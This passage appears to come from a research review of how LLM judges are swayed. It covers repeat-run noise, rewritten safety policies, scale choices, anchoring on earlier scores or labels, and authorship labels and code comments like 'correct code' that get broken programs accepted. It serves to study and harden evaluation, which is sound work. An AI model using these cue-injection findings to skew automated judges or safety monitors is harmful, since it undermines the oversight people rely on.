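Kim and colleagues use Gemma and GPT-5.4 to argue for subtracting noise, the disagreement a judge shows when the same prompt is repeated. The two judges agree with their original scores about equally often after the scale is reversed, but Gemma's agreement falls four times as far because it starts from a higher level on repeat runs. A team that needs the same score under either scale would therefore do about equally well with either judge. Only GPT-4o mini and Gemma meet the 0.90 standard for repeat agreement that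 JudgeSense uses, so noise may be hiding some of the effect of reversal in the other four judges.

The main baseline also repeats only the normal scale. If a judge is noisier on the reversed scale, this baseline overstates the effect of reversal, so the researchers added a second reversed run in a supplementary analysis. The study used published human ratings, so it doesn't show how people would handle a reversed scale. Raters used to five-star reviews might also make mistakes if 1 meant excellent.

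### Safety policies with the same content

A safety judge's rubric is a written policy. Weng and colleagues rewrote a six-point policy in three ways that preserved its content. One clause in the original read "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The first rewrite changed the syntax, for example from active to passive voice. The second substituted synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third put the exception first, saying that sharing is acceptable when authorization has been verified and is a violation otherwise.

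Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the force of the obligation, the exceptions and the verdict to return when in doubt. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found every point unchanged. The annotators accepted 97% of the rewrites at the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. This check is much stricter than those in most paraphrase studies.

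The table's columns for the three rewrites show how far the flip rate rose above the judge's own noise, in percentage points. The last column shows the raw flip rate when a deliberately lenient policy replaced a strict one.

| Judge | Noise | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception first | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
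| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

The paper's headline figure is 9.1%, for DeepSeek with the exception first, but its detailed results give 10.4% for Gemini with new syntax. Gemini's figures also exclude replies the software could not read. Counting each unreadable reply to a rewritten policy as a flip would raise Gemini's average over the three rewrites from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

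GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts differed from the original on about 8% of records after a rewrite, but they also differed on 6.8% when the policy stayed the same. Noise therefore accounts for about six of every seven raw flips, and subtracting it leaves 1.1 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 had fewer raw flips, but the rewriting caused almost all of them.

In Weng and colleagues' study, switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, several times the effect of any equivalent rewrite, and all but one of the changes went from unsafe to safe. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to equivalent rewrites as to real changes of policy. The judges clearly responded to the policy's content, but several also responded to its layout, by enough to matter when two agents have similar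 safety scores.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, changed its verdicts at least as often with identical prompts as with equivalent rewrites. The researchers still rate it "fragile", because 31% of its verdict changes came from equivalent rewrites on records with an undisputed human label. But they did not subtract the changes that identical prompts also produce, so the 31% is better evidence of noise than of sensitivity to wording.

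A judge's low sensitivity to rewrites of one policy may not carry over to another. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive to rewrites of the first policy but the most sensitive to rewrites of the second, at 6.1 points.

### Rules written as negations

A rule can also be reworded as a negation without changing what it requires. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested judges on Korean customer-support dialogues, with the same requirement written once as an affirmative statement and once as a negation. The judges did about equally well in Korean and English with affirmative rules, but agreement fell far more in Korean than in English when the rules were negated.

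In one case, the judge identified the relevant behavior in the dialogue but applied the negated rule backwards. Its reasoning would have looked sound to a reviewer who did not check it against the verdict.

Weng and colleagues also point out that such flips reveal errors even without correct labels. If a judge gives different verdicts under two rules that mean the same thing, one of the verdicts must be wrong. A flip rate of 10% therefore means that at least 5% of all verdicts are errors, though the flips don't show which ones. In one of their examples, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, and the judge called this unsafe under the original policy but safe under the rewritten one.

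### Round numbers on wide scales

LLM judges do not use all the numbers on a longer scale, which limits the finer distinctions it should allow. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a 1–100 scale. Most fell between 70 and 100, and almost none were below 60. Scores such as 90 and 95 were far more common than neighbors such as 92. People also show this round-number bias.

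The same study compared several scales with GPT-4 as judge. The table gives Kendall's τ with expert ratings of summaries, averaged over four criteria.

| Scale | One score, temperature 0 | Average of ten scores, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With a single score, the 1–10 scale was clearly best. The advantage disappeared when the researchers averaged ten scores, which suggests that the 1–5 scale did poorly mainly because it produced so many ties. The single-score ranking also varied by criterion, with the 1–100 scale doing best on coherence (τ = 0.463) and worst on fluency (τ = 0.308).

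### Newer comparisons of scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement, which reaches 1 only if the scores themselves match. If a person scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 and a judge scores them 2, 3 and 4, Pearson's r is 1 but the intraclass correlation is 0.67.

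Agreement between the average judge score and the average human score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. But agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for MT-Bench and on the 0–100 scale for a test of sentence similarity. Mistral 7B, taken alone, also agreed best with people on the 0–100 scale. Each of the six benchmarks supplied only 25 items, so these exceptions may be due to chance.

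Part of the weakness of the 0–10 scale came from the human raters. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women barely changed. The LLM judges' agreement with the women also fell, but much less than their agreement with the men. A different group of raters might have produced a smaller gap.

The study also measured how well each judge agreed with itself across the three scales. The average was 0.958 on moral choices but only 0.740 on MT-Bench. The judges ran at temperature 1, and the researchers did not repeat any scale as a baseline, so an unknown share of the disagreement on MT-Bench is noise.

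*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each on scales of 1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1 and 0–100. The researchers converted every score to the 1–7 scale and compared it with the average of 10 to 15 human ratings.

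Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points. The −3 to 3 scale caused most of the differences, and without it the typical difference was 0.07 points. Judges using that scale overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they read 0 as "not toxic". A harmless sentence should get −3, which converts to 1, but a 0 converts to 4, the middle of the scale. Prompts that explained each value reduced the error.

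The average error was 0.44 points on the two finer scales and 0.55 on the two coarser ones. This difference probably overstates the value of precision, because the coarser pair includes the −3 to 3 scale and because even a perfect judge cannot match a human average of 3.4 if it is limited to whole numbers.

The scale can also affect which judge looks best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of the ten judges on the seven-point sentiment scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale.

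These studies found different scales to work best partly because their methods differed. Stureborg and colleagues required whole numbers and measured rank order, so a longer scale helped by breaking ties. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which removes that advantage, and measured whether the scores matched. None of the studies establishes a best scale for every task. The more dependable finding is that scores from different scales are not interchangeable, even after conversion. The choice of end points can also matter. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 judges were sensitive to shifts in the score range, such as to 2–4.

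### Reversed criteria

Reversing a criterion, unlike renumbering it, should change the judge's verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. For each of 1,000 conversations, they had a small model, Mistral 7B, rewrite one criterion to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, then assessed the same answer under both versions of the criterion.

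| Verdicts under the two criteria | Answers by Gemma 7B | Answers by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The same judge failed to reverse its verdict in 83.2% of cases for Gemma's answers and 67.8% for Llama's. In almost all of these failures, it found the criterion violated whichever way the criterion was written.

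Some of these verdicts may have been correct. If the criterion is "States the correct dose" and the rewritten version is "States an incorrect dose", an answer that mentions no dose meets neither. Only a strict negation, "Does not state the correct dose", guarantees that an answer meets exactly one of the two. The researchers checked by hand that each rewrite reversed the meaning, but a reversal is not always a strict negation. The two percentages are therefore best read as upper limits on the judge's error.

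A second experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. Mistral 7B wrote one answer to satisfy each criterion and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the judge did only modestly better than chance. Some of the answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, because Mistral 7B is a small model.

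Qwen2.5 7B is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current judges. The newer safety judges changed at least 32% of their verdicts when the policy became lenient, almost always in the right direction.

### Why a test needs both kinds of change

Qwen2.5 7B found most criteria violated however they were written. A judge like that could do very well on tests that only reorder or relabel the rubric. The table shows how four imaginary judges would score on yes-or-no criteria. "Same verdict" is the share of verdicts that stay the same after a harmless change, and "reversed verdict" is the share that switch when a strict negation replaces the criterion.

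| Judge | Same verdict | Reversed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the criterion | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "violated" | 100% | 0% |
| Switches whenever the prompt looks different | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |

Testing only with reversed criteria would not be enough either, because it cannot distinguish a good judge from one that reacts to any edit.

Noise lowers the share of verdicts that survive a harmless change. But it can raise the share that reverse, even for a judge that ignores the criterion, because some random flips look like correct reversals. The guessing judge, which reads nothing, reverses 50% of its verdicts, far more than Qwen2.5 7B did.

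Counting the changes in each direction helps to distinguish a systematic shift from random flips, which would go both ways. When the lenient policy replaced the strict one, GPT-5.4 mini changed 122 verdicts from unsafe to safe and only one from safe to unsafe.

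## Showing the judge earlier scores

A number can influence a person's estimate even when it has nothing to do with the question, an effect known as anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe an experiment in which a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and participants then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they have seen and adjust too little. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research that found anchoring in court sentencing, negotiations and property valuation, even among experts and people who knew about the effect.

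An earlier score can appear in an LLM judge's own output, in metadata about a previous attempt, or next to a reference answer. A language model calculates each token from all the text before it, so any score in that text can affect the next score. This may differ from the cause of anchoring in people. Research summarized in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models are most susceptible to anchoring when their confidence is low, even if their answers are accurate.

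### Several scores in one output

Asking for several scores in one reply is cheaper than sending the same text to the judge several times. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single reply. Consistency means that the facts in the summary match the article. A well-organized summary can still get the facts wrong, so the scores for coherence and consistency should often differ. But GPT-4's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores.

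The human figure exaggerates the contrast because the experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores. GPT-4 gave low consistency scores much more often.

The researchers also tested whether the order in which the judge scores the attributes affects accuracy. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and moved coherence from first place to last. Kendall's τ with the expert ratings was 0.400 when the judge scored coherence first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. Accuracy mostly fell as coherence moved later, but by no more than 0.041, and the test covered only one attribute and one old model.

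A further comparison suggests that the effect on GPT-4's scores was also modest. Averaged over the four attributes, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.513 between scores given separately and scores given together, and 0.587 between repeated samples. Combining the attributes therefore changed the scores only somewhat more than running the judge again did. The difference was largest for relevance, the last attribute in the list (0.421 compared with 0.589).

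### How much of the correlation is legitimate

Scores for different attributes should correlate somewhat, because a careful writer tends to produce text that is both well organized and accurate. Stureborg and colleagues accept that the correlation between GPT-4's scores is partly valid. To isolate the effect of a shared output, a tester can have the same judge score the same texts twice, once with all the attributes in one call and once with a separate call for each.

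*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this with practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, in which each essay gets five scores. The study measured the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences every score. A statistical model first predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. Sunkavalli then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and calculated the correlations between the differences. Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. Both scores are 40 points above the prediction, and if the two scores often deviate together like this across many essays, the differences will be correlated.

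When six inexpensive judges gave all five scores in one output, the median correlation was 0.31. When each score came from a separate call, the median was 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. About half of the halo in this test therefore came from the shared output. The rest may reflect a general impression that the judge forms from the essay itself, or real links between skills that the statistical model did not account for.

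It is less clear whether judges have a stronger halo effect than people. Sunkavalli compared eleven judges with trained raters on two sets of English essays, using the same criteria for both. On the first set, the judges' median correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. But an earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for judges and humans, had suggested that the judges' halo effect was stronger. The human values also depended heavily on whether the statistical model included the judges. Sunkavalli therefore considers the question open, and GPT-4's 0.979 should not be taken as typical of all judges.

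Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also tested newer judges both ways. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash assess one criterion at a time and then whole rubrics at once. Switching between the two did not change the study's main conclusions about how these judges compare with cheaper classifiers. This doesn't rule out anchoring, because a judge's overall accuracy can stay about the same while the scores it gives an answer on different criteria become more alike. Judging criteria separately takes one request per criterion, but the researchers report that the cost rises by much less than the number of requests.

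### A previous score in the metadata

In many systems, one model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and the writer revises it until the score is high enough. The score from an earlier attempt can remain in the judge's next prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect by showing judges the same answers under three conditions:

- **No metadata:** the prompt contains only the task, the answer and the rubric.
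- **Revision notice:** the prompt also states that the answer is a revision.
- **Prior score:** the prompt includes the revision notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a score chosen at random from 0 up to 3.99.

The judges scored answers from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. The prior scores were always below 4 because an accepted answer would not return for revision.

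The test used 20 answers, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not exceptional. The text of each answer never changed and the prior score was random, so the score contained no information about the answer's quality. Eight judges scored every answer 100 times in each of three conditions at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

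The table compares the prior-score condition with no metadata.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

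The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The three Llama judges showed no consistent trend with size. The increases in acceptance for the last two judges could be due to chance.

Gemma's average score fell about a quarter as much as DeepSeek R1's, but its acceptance rate fell more, which can happen when many scores are close to the cutoff.

The study has only 20 answers, so the number of calls makes the results look more precise than they are. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −1.139 to −0.245, because the effect varied a lot between answers. The average drop across the eight judges was only 0.05 points for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three types of task.

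The prior-score condition lowered scores even when they had room to rise. In 60 combinations of judge and answer where the average without metadata was at least 3.0 but below 4.5, it lowered those averages by 0.227 points. The whole effect therefore can't come from answers that already score close to 5, where any disturbance would tend to lower the score because it has little room to rise.

### Whether the number itself matters

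The prior-score condition adds both an attempt number and a score, so the score alone may not have caused the drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that separating their effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

They looked more closely at GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, which they chose because it showed a strong effect. The average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the prior score. The revision notice alone accounted for nearly a third of the drop.

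The researchers also recorded the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to the first digit of its score. Without metadata, a 5 had a probability of 92.6% and a 4 had 7.4%. In the prior-score condition, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100%. The result was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

This differs from the wheel experiment, in which the higher number led to higher estimates. The judge may have treated any score below 4 as a sign that the answer had already failed. In the same test on three Llama judges, the smallest showed a similar but much weaker pattern, and the other two showed essentially no effect.

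Yet the value of the prior score did matter for another answer, a summary that the researchers used to test remedies. GPT-4.1's score for this summary rose by 0.267 points for each additional point in the prior score. A straight line with this slope gives a score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0, and about 4.2 after a 3.9. The average without metadata was 4.245, so a prior score just below the cutoff had almost no effect. This looks much more like ordinary anchoring than the result for the earlier answer did, even though the judge was the same.

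Showing the judge high earlier scores too would help to distinguish these explanations. If seeing an earlier score of 4.8 raised the judge's own score, that would be evidence that the judge moves its score toward the one it sees. The experiment used only earlier scores below 4, so it shows that a failing score can make a judge harsher, but not that a high one would make it more generous.

### Wrong labels on real messages

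Kapetanovic and colleagues at Infobip, a communications company, also tested GPT-4.1 on data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labeled each of 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier based on Llama 3 8B had matched the human label on about half of them.

GPT-4.1 first reassessed the 222 messages that the classifier had labeled incorrectly.

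| Information in the prompt | Errors corrected | Wrong label repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No metadata | 21.62% | 65.77% |
| Revision notice | 22.97% | 65.77% |
| Revision notice, attempt number and wrong label | 11.26% | 81.53% |

Corrections fell from 48 to 25 when the wrong label was included. The label is the most likely cause because the revision notice had almost no effect by itself, but the attempt number again appeared alongside the label.

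The classifier had labeled the other 219 messages correctly. When the researchers gave each one a random wrong label, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had judged 167 of these messages correctly without metadata, but it switched to the wrong label in the prompt for 17 of them. So an earlier label can introduce new errors as well as preserve old ones.

### Reference answers with a score

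The judge can also see a score attached to a reference answer, like the summary that "deserves a 5" in the invented prompt about the bridge. Li, Dou and colleagues tested references that deserved each score from 1 to 5, using BiGGen Bench and another dataset, FLASK. Both datasets supply answers worth a 5. For the lower scores, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing an answer to fit the rubric's description and checking it, until it matched the intended score.

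References scored from 1 to 4 pulled the judges' ratings toward the reference score, especially clearly for DeepSeek V3 and the two Qwen3 judges. Full-mark references did not have this effect and consistently produced some of the highest correlations with human ratings. Li, Dou and colleagues therefore recommend using only full-mark references.

But adding a full-mark reference to the prompt also changed between 35% and 49% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset. For GPT-4o on BiGGen Bench, it changed 46% of scores, while reversing the order of the rubric changed 24%. The better correlations suggest that many of the changes from adding a reference were improvements.

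The experiment can't show how much of the pull came from the reference's score, because the reference's text changed too. If an answer closely resembles a reference that deserves a 2, giving it a 2 may be correct. Showing the same reference with and without its score would isolate the score's effect. The same check is useful when a team adds scored examples to calibrate a judge.

Full-mark references worked better, possibly because few of the judged answers were as good as the reference. The judge could then use it as a standard, while more answers would have seemed to match a middling reference.

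### Earlier decisions on similar cases

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a past case's recorded verdict from the effect of the case's text. The model received a written policy, a new refund or claim request and three similar past cases, and had to approve or deny the request under the policy.

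In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed its online co-op mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in one of six runs when it was shown no past cases, and in none of six when it was shown three past cases marked as denied. When the researchers changed only those three decisions to "approve", it approved the request every time.

The table shows the approval rate over 65 requests that were close calls for this model. Without past cases, the rate was 55.1%.

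| Decisions recorded for the past cases | Facts that support approval | Facts that support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Averaged over both columns, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. The same change raised it by 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of invented policies, the increase was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These are recent models, so some newer judges are sensitive to earlier verdicts too.

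The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the records showed no decisions, DeepSeek approved fewer requests if it was shown cases that deserved approval, perhaps because the new request looked weaker in comparison. So even correctly labeled cases may not help. When the facts and the recorded decisions both supported approval, DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests, a smaller share than without any past cases.

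The size of these effects depends on how the researchers chose the past cases, which were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. When the cases came from a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points in a single experiment. The effect was even smaller, 4.0 points, for requests that mostly were not close calls. It would probably be much smaller than the headline figures in a system that retrieves loosely related cases.

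Earlier verdicts can also influence a judge that assesses many items in one conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals. Each test item followed 5 to 50 other items, whose answers were 90% yes, 90% no or evenly split. This history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as strong on items where the model's answers already varied. It was no stronger after 50 earlier items than after five.

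The direction of this effect is uncertain. Temkit describes a shift toward the earlier answers, but the average it reports is negative, which means a shift away from them under the paper's printed formula. Yao and colleagues found a possible shift away in a similar test with DeepSeek. After three requests that clearly deserved approval, the model approved the next one 9.4 points less often than after three that clearly deserved denial, but the confidence interval included zero. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids the effect in either direction.

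### Reasoning and warnings as remedies

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two changes to GPT-4.1's instructions. One required it to analyze the answer criterion by criterion before scoring, and the other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The scores in the table are for a single summary, and the accuracy figures are for the 219 messages with randomly assigned wrong labels. Each pair of figures gives the result without the metadata first, then with it.

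| Instruction | Score for the summary | Change | Accuracy on the messages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245, 3.817 | −0.429 | 76.3%, 68.5% | −7.8 points |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458, 3.825 | −0.633 | 68.0%, 62.6% | −5.5 points |
| Warning | 4.500, 4.043 | −0.457 | 74.4%, 74.4% | 0.0 points |

Neither instruction reduced the drop in the summary's score. Step-by-step analysis made the drop larger and made the score depend more on the value of the prior score. The warning removed that dependence, so a prior score of 1.0 had about the same effect as a 3.9, but the summary's score still fell by almost half a point.

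The warning also raised the score when there was no metadata to disregard. A tester who compared only the warned score of 4.043 with the original 4.245 would conclude that the warning had cut the drop by more than half. Each instruction therefore needs its own baseline without metadata.

The warning worked better on the messages. It left accuracy unchanged on average, though the confidence interval allows for a loss of about five points. Seven of 163 correct verdicts still changed to match the wrong label in the prompt. Step-by-step analysis was not clearly better than the original instruction, and it lowered accuracy even without metadata. These results are from one model, and the numerical test used only one text, so they don't show that warnings generally work for labels and fail for scores.

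Models trained to reason before answering may be less susceptible to anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found only mild anchoring in reasoning models on estimation questions. When Yao and colleagues turned on DeepSeek's thinking mode, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points, still a large effect. But DeepSeek R1, the dedicated reasoning model in the prior-score experiment, lowered its scores more than several judges that do not reason first.

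Removing the earlier score is more reliable because a score that isn't in the prompt can't influence the judge. When a judge scores several attributes, this means using a separate call for each one, as Stureborg and colleagues recommend. When it scores a revision, this means leaving the prior score and attempt number out of the prompt.

Removing labels from past cases is less complete, because the judge still sees the facts. Yao and colleagues tested this by reversing a quarter of the stored decisions. Reversing decisions at random shifted new decisions in the wrong direction by 18.3 points, and hiding all the labels reduced this to 2.9. When they reversed the decisions on the cases most likely to be retrieved, hiding the labels reduced the shift from 40.2 points to 16.7. Having a second model decide each past case again worked better there, leaving a shift of 4.9 to 9.8 points, but it requires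 extra calls and introduces that model's errors.

### When an earlier score is useful evidence

An earlier score can also be real evidence of quality. A person who learns that a competent colleague gave an essay a 2 has good reason to reread it before giving it a 4. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that earlier scores can help human raters whose individual judgments are noisy. Their LLM judges had no information indicating that the earlier scores were random. Lowering a score could therefore be rational, but it does show that the second judgment was not independent.

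How much weight an earlier score deserves depends on its accuracy. Let x be the judge's own score and a the earlier one, with error variances v and w. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the best weighted average is:

(w × x + v × a) ÷ (v + w)

Suppose the judge would give a 4 and the earlier score is a 2. If the two are equally accurate, the best estimate is 3. If the earlier score has three times the error variance of the judge's, the best estimate is 3.5. A random score should get no weight, and neither should a score for an earlier draft unless that draft's quality is a good guide to the revision's.

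The compliance data give this argument some support. Across both groups of messages, GPT-4.1 without metadata matched the human label on 215 of 441 (49%), and the earlier classifier matched it on 219. The classifier's labels were therefore about as accurate as GPT-4.1's own, and a judge could reasonably have given them some weight. The experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it cannot show whether access to all the classifier's labels would have helped or hurt overall.

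Even so, putting the earlier score in the prompt is a poor way to use it. The judge may give it far too much weight, and the team can't easily tell how much. If the second judgment is meant to catch the first judge's mistakes, it must be able to differ from the first. Keeping the two scores separate also prevents double counting. In the example above, a judge shown the 2 might correctly return a 3. If the team then averages that 3 with the original 2, the result is 2.5, which gives the earlier score three-quarters of the weight. Scoring the answer without the earlier score and then averaging the two gives the intended 3.

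## Adding authorship labels, hints and stated consequences

Besides an earlier score, which refers to the quality of an answer, an evaluation prompt can contain a line about who wrote the answer, a comment in which the author vouches for it, or a statement of what will happen after the verdict. To test whether such a cue changes the verdict, a tester keeps the answer fixed and varies only the cue.

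### Conditions for a fair test

Suppose a judge gives a summary a 3.0 when the prompt credits an expert and a 2.4 when it credits a beginner. Finding the source of the 0.6 difference requires a score for the same summary without a label. A 3.0 would mean that the beginner label lowers the score, and a 2.4 would mean that the expert label raises it.

Adding a neutral label, such as "Written by: Author 17", tests whether any extra line shifts the score, and running the unlabeled prompt a second time measures noise. In a pairwise test, the tester swaps the labels but keeps the answers in the same order.

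### Answers labeled as the judge's own

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material without a personal writing style. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. The judges first rated all the selections without labels, scoring each on four criteria from 1 to 7.

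For each judge, the researchers then formed 40 pairs. Each pair matched one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated about the same. The judge rated every selection twice more, once labeled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

| True source | Average with "own" label | Average with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
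| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label was worth 0.43 points more than the "other" label, and the true source made almost no difference. (Without labels, the judges showed little preference for their own selections after the researchers controlled for quality and severity.)

Compared with the unlabeled ratings, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them, by 0.28, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them, by 0.34. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, so the extra sentence itself may have affected scores. The study had no neutral label to measure this effect, but the 0.43 difference between the two labeled prompts does not depend on one.

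The effect was smaller when the same judges rated research proposals on a 1–10 scale. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so a label can shift different criteria in opposite directions.

### Human, expert and other author labels

Six older judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. The table gives the results for the creative texts. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose a text when it had the first label and when it had the second.

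| Judge | Human, not LLM | Written in 2025, not 1950 | Educated author, not uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |

Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity had small, inconsistent effects. On factual questions, GPT-4o favored answers labeled as human-written by only 6 points, but it favored answers labeled as from an "expert" over those from an "unknown source" by 18 points. The published results compare swapped labels without an unlabeled condition, so they can't separate a bonus for one author from a penalty for the other.

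Authorship labels do not sway LLM judges on every task. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and language models assessed arguments with and without logical fallacies, labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. The labels shifted people's judgments, but the models' judgments remained stable.

### Comments and notes in code judging

Tests can establish which programs work, so researchers can use code to check whether a cue leads a judge to a wrong verdict. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages and removed their comments. They then added a single comment that either called the program "correct code" or credited it to an expert or a beginner.

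The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of Python programs each judge accepted. The first figure in each cell is for correct programs and the second is for incorrect ones.

| Judge | "Correct code" | Expert author | Beginner author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +7.5, +12.1 | −0.1, +2.3 | −5.1, −7.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +8.4, +11.7 | +1.6, +3.3 | −3.7, −4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +18.6, +15.4 | −1.0, −0.6 | −11.0, −6.1 |
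| Llama 3.1 70B | +34.3, +25.4 | −2.8, 0.0 | +0.5, −1.4 |

In the paper's opening example, a comment crediting an expert leads the judge to accept what it had correctly rejected. On average, though, crediting an expert had little effect, and simply claiming correctness was much more persuasive.

Overall accuracy can hide this effect. With the "correct code" comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy on the two groups rose by 1.6 points, even though it accepted many more broken programs. Asking Gemini to write test cases first reduced the comment's effect on incorrect programs from 11.7 to 6.7 points, but it also made Gemini accept fewer of the uncommented correct programs (63.8%, down from 79.7%).

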